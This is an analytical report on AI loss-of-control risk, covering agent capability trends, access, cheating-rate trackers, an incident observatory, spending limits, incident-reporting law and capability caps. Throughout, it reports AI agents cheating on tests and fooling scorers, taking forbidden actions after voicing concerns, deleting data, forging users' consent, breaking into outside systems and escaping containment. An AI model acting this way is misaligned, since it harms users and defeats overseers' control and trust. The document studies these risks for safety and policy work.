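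Another participant objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, and revolutionaries executed Louis XVI. I think this history supports Davidson on one point, since these rulers could see the threat and resisted it, although they still lost.

Leaders might also see the danger but fail to cooperate. One of Kulveit's co-authors suggests that some would accept a deal in which they stay rich and powerful for a century, after which their AI does as it pleases. Others would have to make similar deals to keep up, just as rival states may give AI military authority to keep up with each other.

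Davidson and Kulveit also disagree about culture. Davidson expects people to copy those who visibly flourish, so that harmful ideas lose influence. Kulveit replies that culture shapes what people want, so whoever produces most of it can change the demand for it. He notes that anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan already influence political debate in the US, although the people behind them have little money. Another commenter is more hopeful and suggests that groups defending human interests might need only 1 per cent of the funding to produce content about as engaging as everyone else's.

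### What counts as aligned

Part of this disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit means an AI system that does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts between those wants tolerably well. He thinks gradual disempowerment could happen with such systems, but accepts that it would not happen if AI carried out humanity's considered wishes. Davidson thinks even the weaker kind of alignment would make gradual disempowerment much less worrying than power-seeking AI. He guesses that everyone losing power despite technical alignment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

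Davidson did find one version more convincing than he expected. In it, AI systems are slightly misaligned but don't seek power, and hundreds of companies compete to sell products based on them. Customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks. People who insist on truthful AI use it less and start fewer companies, so they gradually lose influence. Davidson doubts this would last, because companies would set millions of AI systems to work on alignment. Those systems would probably either solve the problem or turn out to be misaligned enough to sabotage the work.

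His argument is strongest against the claim that *everyone* would lose power. If fifty owners still directed the AI systems, that would be tyranny rather than loss of control to AI, but most people would be about as powerless either way.

### Votes and resistance

*How to Count AIs* (2026) gives another reason for optimism, which is that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which this could change because robots become legal persons and humans end up as a minority of the electorate. But people would presumably have to give robots the vote first. More likely, people would keep their votes but have little power to punish a government that ignored or rigged an election.

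Davidson adds that a gradual process gives people time to understand it and respond, with AI's help. This is true only if people keep the means to respond for long enough. Workers in the imaginary country could more easily demand a new tax system while they supplied 69 per cent of the revenue than after their share fell to 14 per cent.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and Kasirzadeh for describing only feedback that makes matters worse. They leave out the conflict and organised resistance that new technologies often provoke. People also act on what they expect, as when customers who fear a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Fear of disempowerment could therefore lead to mass protests or bans well before AI could replace most workers.

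This makes a smooth decline less likely, but it doesn't guarantee that people would keep control. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of very advanced AI, and thinks it could disrupt society as much as the technology itself.

### Models and evidence from 2025 and 2026

The theory predicts that governments will pay less attention to citizens as they need citizens' work less. This is hard to test because democracy is already declining for other reasons. V-Dem, a project that measures democracy, estimates that 41 per cent of the world's people live in countries that are becoming more authoritarian (Fortune, 2026). Researchers also disagree about what caused democracy, so they can't say how much it depends on the value of human work.

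Economic models can at least help identify which assumptions matter. Gomes (2026) models a government that uses digital surveillance to stay in power. A deeply autocratic state can coexist with rapid progress in AI if the surveillance works well, but if it works badly, greater repression causes AI technology, output and welfare to decline. So whether repressive countries fall behind depends partly on how good surveillance becomes.

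*Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* (2025) compares several simple models of an economy in which AI takes over human work. In most of them, taxes and cooperative ownership slow the shift of economic power to AI. In one model, where AI-created wealth builds up very unequally, power remains highly concentrated despite taxation. These results follow from the equations chosen and aren't measurements of any real economy.

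*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for disempowerment in how people actually use AI models. It links this to the larger theory of gradual disempowerment by suggesting that if people working with AI outcompete those working without it, but their work reflects human values less well, more of the economy and culture will drift away from those values. Studying individual use can reveal distorted values or judgements, but it can't show whether the effect spreads through society or becomes permanent.

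A more direct test would compare countries where tax revenue shifts from wages to AI profits at different speeds, and check whether governments cut spending on citizens more where the shift is faster. It would need many years of data, and by then the countries that had shifted furthest might find it hard to reverse course.

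## Whether vulnerability is growing, and what slows it

Finding out whether societies gradually lose control to AI could take decades, but researchers already have data on each part of Apollo Research's model. In 2026, capability rose quickly and people gave agents more to do. Misbehaviour has no clear trend because it differs greatly between AI models.

### Capability: the length of tasks agents finish

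The best-known measure of capability is METR's *time horizon*. METR estimates how long skilled people need for each of a set of software tasks, then has an AI agent attempt the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it fits a curve to the results, which has this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the agent's 50 per cent time horizon, and k sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and k is 1, the agent finishes half of 12-hour tasks, 80 per cent of 3-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 48-hour tasks. The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the agent runs. Agents usually work several times faster than people.

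In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon METR had measured, at about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours. Cotra had predicted in January that the record would be 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought this was much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). From 2019 to 2025, horizons doubled a little less than twice a year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a faster pace of one doubling every four months, which would multiply the horizon by eight in a year.

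The measure then stopped working for the best models. In May METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. In June METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't put an upper limit on what the model could do. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model METR had tested with its standard agent software, so its estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating (METR 2026). METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November.

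The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the others. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. However, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth was thus less impressive than it looked, and recent growth is more impressive by comparison.

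A bigger question is whether the horizons apply to real work, since METR's original tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's work. The benchmarks implied that by September the best model could finish 26.7-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When the comparison is limited to the same models, the benchmark estimates are still 33 and 41 times higher.

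OpenAI also says its agents finish 46 per cent of research tasks that take two to four hours (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). This is compatible with an 80 per cent success rate on 12-minute tasks if success falls slowly as tasks get longer. On METR's curve, an h of two and a half hours and a k of 0.55 would produce both results. Such an agent can do some long tasks but isn't dependable even on short ones. Results also vary by type of work. The agents managed 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

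Low reliability makes the AI-led route to vulnerability harder, because an agent that has to hide for weeks must make few mistakes. On the human-led route, it makes malfunctions more likely if people grant the AI access anyway.

Models' judgement is improving from a lower base. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Newsroom America reports, however, that the newest models are "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers, but METR (2026) thought it was still unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully.

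AI may already be speeding up its own development. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's November assessment of Anthropic found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. But its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

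### Access: how much people let agents do

Nobody has a measure of access comparable to the time horizon. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which studied how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. New users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest uninterrupted stretches of work (the top 0.1 per cent) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45.

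Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have stopped approving every step and started watching for trouble. Watching may be a better use of their attention when mistakes build up slowly, but it would not have saved PocketOS's database, which an agent deleted in nine seconds. Anthropic judged only 0.8 per cent of the actions it studied on its developer platform to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions would take eight irreversible ones.

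Access has probably grown fastest inside AI companies. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its agents do three days' work for every day of work its researchers do. A researcher who spent all day checking that work would have 20 minutes for each hour of it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that researchers often run several agents at once and that their use of agents is growing faster than other teams'. People still choose the priorities and decide whether to deploy a system.

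These figures measure how much agents work, which is only loosely related to how much harm they could do. A thousand agents that can only read documents may be safer than one with an administrator's password. Outsiders can't tell whether access is becoming more dangerous unless companies publish how many of their agents can spend money, change live systems or start other agents. OpenAI and Anthropic don't routinely publish this.

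### Triggers: how often models misbehave

In early December the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), which shows how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

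The worst of these models cheated almost 80 times as often as the best. Companies that use AI can therefore lower their risk a lot by choosing a different model. The low rates also show that a model can be highly capable without cheating often, since GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the most capable models available.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest cheating rate METR had found in June. Comparing that result with Gray Swan's doesn't establish that OpenAI has made progress, because the two used different tasks and the tracker is only a few days old. Models also behave differently under different conditions. Britain's AI Security Institute found that every leading model it tested tried to cheat on hacking tests without being prompted. It treats its results as lower bounds because the AI monitor it used to find the cheating may miss some cases. Sol sometimes raised concerns about a forbidden action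 and then took it anyway.

Cheating can become more dangerous even if its rate stays constant. According to The Decoder, the institute warns that more capable models may find methods that do more harm and are harder to detect. Comparisons over time also become less reliable, because a model that hides its cheating better will seem to cheat less.

### The Loss of Control Observatory

Tests can't show how often agents misbehave for ordinary users. The Loss of Control Observatory tries to find out from posts on the social network X. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs it with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) say they look for public evidence because behaviour in a laboratory may never occur in real use, and laboratory tests can't detect an incident as it happens.

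The Observatory's first study, published in March, found nearly 700 cases in which chatbots and agents ignored instructions, evaded safeguards or deceived people. Some of these systems deleted emails and files without permission, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026). In July the Observatory recorded more than 300 incidents, almost double June's number. By late August its total for 2026 was over 1,600 (The News International, *AI loss of control incidents hit record high*, 2026).

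Most of the incidents did no significant harm. In one, an agent called OpenClaw got its user into a full morning gym class by removing another member from the waiting list. The user hadn't asked for this, and the agent apologised but couldn't undo the change (The News International, *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month*, 2026). Other agents copied their users' writing style to forge consent. On Apollo's scale these are Deviations, but an agent that forges its user's consent defeats a safeguard that many companies rely on.

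An incident enters the database only if a user notices it, recognises that it matters and posts about it on X. Most of the people who did so this year were software developers, says Eastern Eye. The number of reports therefore depends on three things:

reports = uses × incidents per use × share of incidents that people post

If reports double, any of the three could be responsible. The table gives four invented explanations, each of which would produce the same doubling.

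| What changed | Uses | Incidents per use | Share posted | Actual incidents | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People used agents more | ×2 | ×1 | ×1 | ×2 | ×2 |
| Agents behaved worse | ×1 | ×2 | ×1 | ×2 | ×2 |
| Users paid more attention | ×1 | ×1 | ×2 | ×1 | ×2 |
| Use grew faster than behaviour improved | ×2.5 | ×0.8 | ×1 | ×2 | ×2 |

Public attention could plausibly explain the July figures, because news of the attack on Hugging Face came out mid-month and may have encouraged people to post. Growth in use must also explain some of the rise since last year. The Observatory's figures can't separate these causes, so they don't show that agents have become more likely to misbehave.

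If people use agents twice as much, the danger to society grows even if the agents behave as before. Suppose one run in 100 million causes a severe accident. With 10 million runs a month, the chance of at least one such accident in a month is 9.5 per cent. With 20 million, it is 18 per cent. A government planning for emergencies therefore needs to know the total risk across all runs, not just the risk per run that a user needs when deciding whether to trust an agent.

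The Observatory's researchers also say that a growing share of incidents involve more severe deception or conflict with what the user wanted. This is better evidence of worsening behaviour than the number of incidents, because doubling the number of users wouldn't by itself change the share. But the share could also rise if users lost interest in posting minor cases, and it could be too low because users can't report deception they haven't noticed.

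Companies could settle much of this by publishing the number of incidents per million runs. They have far more data than the Observatory. *AI: Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) quotes an Axios report that in September OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. The Observatory has asked companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents.

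Another measure of the trend is whether incidents happen in tests or in real use. On the Institute for Security and Technology's warning scale, Level 1 means signs of loss of control have appeared only in research or controlled tests, and Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use. In August the institute placed three of that summer's incidents at Level 2. All three began in tests, but the agents reached real systems.

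### Limiting one agent's access

Stix and colleagues recommend limiting deployment context, affordances and permissions, and Apollo Research says organisations can do this today. For example, the office agent that pays invoices might work for a company that has $2 million in the bank and pays 1,000 invoices a month.

| | Without limits | With limits |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | Pays every supplier | Pays only for routine office supplies |
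| Affordances | Email, the internet and the main bank account | One folder of invoices, and a separate account that staff refill to $5,000 each morning |
| Permissions | Any amount to anyone | Up to $500 to an approved supplier; a person must authorise anything else |

If the agent misplaces a decimal point and tries to pay $40,000 for a $40 delivery, the payment fails. If it receives a forged invoice from an unknown supplier, a person will see it. The limits won't catch a forged $300 invoice in an approved supplier's name. But if staff check the account once a week, the limits cap the loss at $25,000 over five working days, down from $2 million.

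The cap matters most when many companies use the same agent. If a shared flaw emptied the accounts of 10,000 such companies, the loss would be $20 billion, or 70 on Apollo's scale, well inside Bounded loss of control. With the limits, the loss would be $250 million, or 57, which is a Deviation. The limits work even if no company predicts the flaw or knows whether it comes from misalignment or malfunction.

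The limits take up staff time. If one invoice in ten needs approval and each takes three minutes, staff spend five hours a month on approvals. After a year without problems, someone will probably suggest raising the $500 limit. Staff may also start approving payments without reading them, so the separate account is a better safeguard than the approvals.

This framework limits access. Nobody has compared organisations that use it with similar ones that don't, so there is no direct evidence of its effect. The incidents of 2025 and 2026 provide indirect evidence. A delay on deletions would have spared PocketOS most of its trouble, and a sealed network would have prevented Claude's break-ins. But OpenAI's agents broke through limits meant to contain them. A spending cap enforced by a bank should stop an office agent, but may not stop thousands of agents that are expert hackers.

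### Reporting duties and emergency plans

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it.

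Almost none of the Observatory's cases would qualify. Even the attack on Hugging Face might not, because nobody was hurt and the agents, though they falsified records, were mainly trying to fool a test's scorer. California is therefore likely to learn about severe incidents and miss the smaller ones that might have warned of them.

The EU's Code of Practice covers more kinds of harm. Developers who follow it must send an initial report within two days if their model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, within ten days for a death, and within 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Breaches include a model copying its own weights out of the company. But a developer can report only what it has noticed, and Anthropic took seven months to discover the break-in of January 2026.

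Reporting helps if people use the reports to fix something, but it doesn't directly change capability, access or propensity. The best evidence that it can help comes from last summer, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, where it found its models' break-ins. However, neither set of rules did much to prompt those disclosures, and California won't publish its first anonymised summary of incidents until 2027.

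Emergency plans take effect after the trigger and can make loss of control shorter and less severe. Somani and colleagues combine them with prevention. They want governments to help secure model weights and the techniques used to build models, and developers to design systems securely from the start and build a strong safety culture. Securing weights limits access by making rogue replication harder.

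OpenAI's experience shows why a plan has to name someone who can act on an alarm. Both in June and in the incident it disclosed in September, staff knew that agents were misbehaving, but the runs continued. Faster detection would have made little difference in either case, though it would have helped Anthropic. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that detection in general has fallen behind capability, while companies have tightened containment since the summer.

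The Observatory wants governments to have emergency powers to restrict AI services temporarily after a severe incident. Such powers could stop a fault from spreading through thousands of companies that use the same model. They could also cause harm if hospitals or power companies had come to depend on that model, so any plan for using them would need to include a way to manage without it. No government has tried this on a large scale, and its effect is unknown.

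### Proposals to limit capability

On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would raise the limits over time, but only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. The Next Web reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested measuring capability by *perplexity*, which is how well a model predicts text:

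perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in five has a perplexity of 5, and a better model has a lower one. Perplexity is precise and easy to compute, and it doesn't run out of hard questions as METR's tasks did.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He offered to collaborate and published Anthropic's figures, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that limiting perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. That objection is especially serious for loss of control, because OpenAI found that cheating became more common during its research model's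 training. A badly chosen limit on capability could therefore make misalignment worse.

Even a good limit on AI capabilities would not restrict what models can access. Existing models were capable enough to break into Hugging Face, and companies could keep giving those models more to do. A limit would mainly prevent new risks from more capable systems and give researchers time to make the current ones safer.

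Companies sometimes slow down on their own. By late September, OpenAI had paused training on its most capable models for the second time since July, according to Parekh. Kahn reports that Pachocki also hopes for a slowdown. But OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and a company that pauses alone may expect its rivals to catch up.

An international agreement could reduce that fear. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. Britain will lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and plans to propose a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of incidents and independent checks. Depending on its terms, the compact could affect capability, access and the response to failures. Countries have yet to negotiate it, so there is nothing to evaluate.

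### Will institutions adapt without new measures?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, much as electricity did. Factories took almost 40 years to benefit fully from electric power, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI just as slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Companies that deploy unreliable systems will lose customers or face lawsuits, and regulators will have time to learn from small failures. If they are right, access will grow much more slowly than capability, and Stix and colleagues have underestimated how much caution slows that growth.

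Much of the evidence from 2026 supports them. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised that models did poorly on METR's open-ended tasks. Institutions have also adapted after failures. Replit separated its customers' live data from their test data, and within days of a failure, Railway added a delay to deletions.

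AI companies are the main exception to slow adoption. They don't have to wait for customers, retrain a cautious workforce or redesign a factory, and they use new models before anyone else can. During a test, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, mostly using a model the company had never released. Slow adoption in the rest of the economy did nothing to prevent that. If loss of control begins inside an AI company, society may not have the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

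Adaptation has also been patchy, and Replit's fix didn't help PocketOS. Learning from failure works well when failures are frequent, visible and small enough to survive. Most agent failures in ordinary companies meet those conditions, so Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about those companies. But the conditions don't hold for a hidden rogue deployment, or for a system whose first serious mistake is permanent.

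### Growth with and without intervention

Stix and colleagues predict that vulnerability will grow if people don't intervene. Nobody has observed what happens without intervention. Every figure from 2026 was gathered while developers were training models to behave, monitoring some of their agents and fixing many of the faults they found. Capability and the use of agents have grown despite these efforts, but the figures don't show how much faster they would have grown without them.

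The closest thing to a test is to remove one safeguard and see what changes. OpenAI's models were much less inclined to attack outside systems when they had the protections included in customers' versions, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 did slightly worse on alignment tests when it was trained without the tasks meant to teach it limits. So safeguards reduce misbehaviour, and a world without them would probably be more dangerous today. But these experiments compare behaviour at one moment, so they can't show whether the danger would keep growing without safeguards.

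Access might grow more slowly without safeguards. The company with the office agent may let it make payments only because of the $5,000 cap, and a hospital might refuse to use an agent that nobody monitored. Safeguards can therefore make each use safer but also increase use. If a safeguard halves the risk of each run but leads people to use agents four times as much, the expected number of accidents doubles. The safeguard would not have reduced society's exposure, but it may still be worth having for the useful work it makes possible.

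It is also hard to imagine people going long without intervening. Within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had halted the model responsible and Anthropic had checked its own tests. Researchers could test whether such responses keep up with the growth in capability and access. They would need incident rates from the same kinds of work before and after each new safeguard, the number of agents in use, and what those agents are allowed to do.
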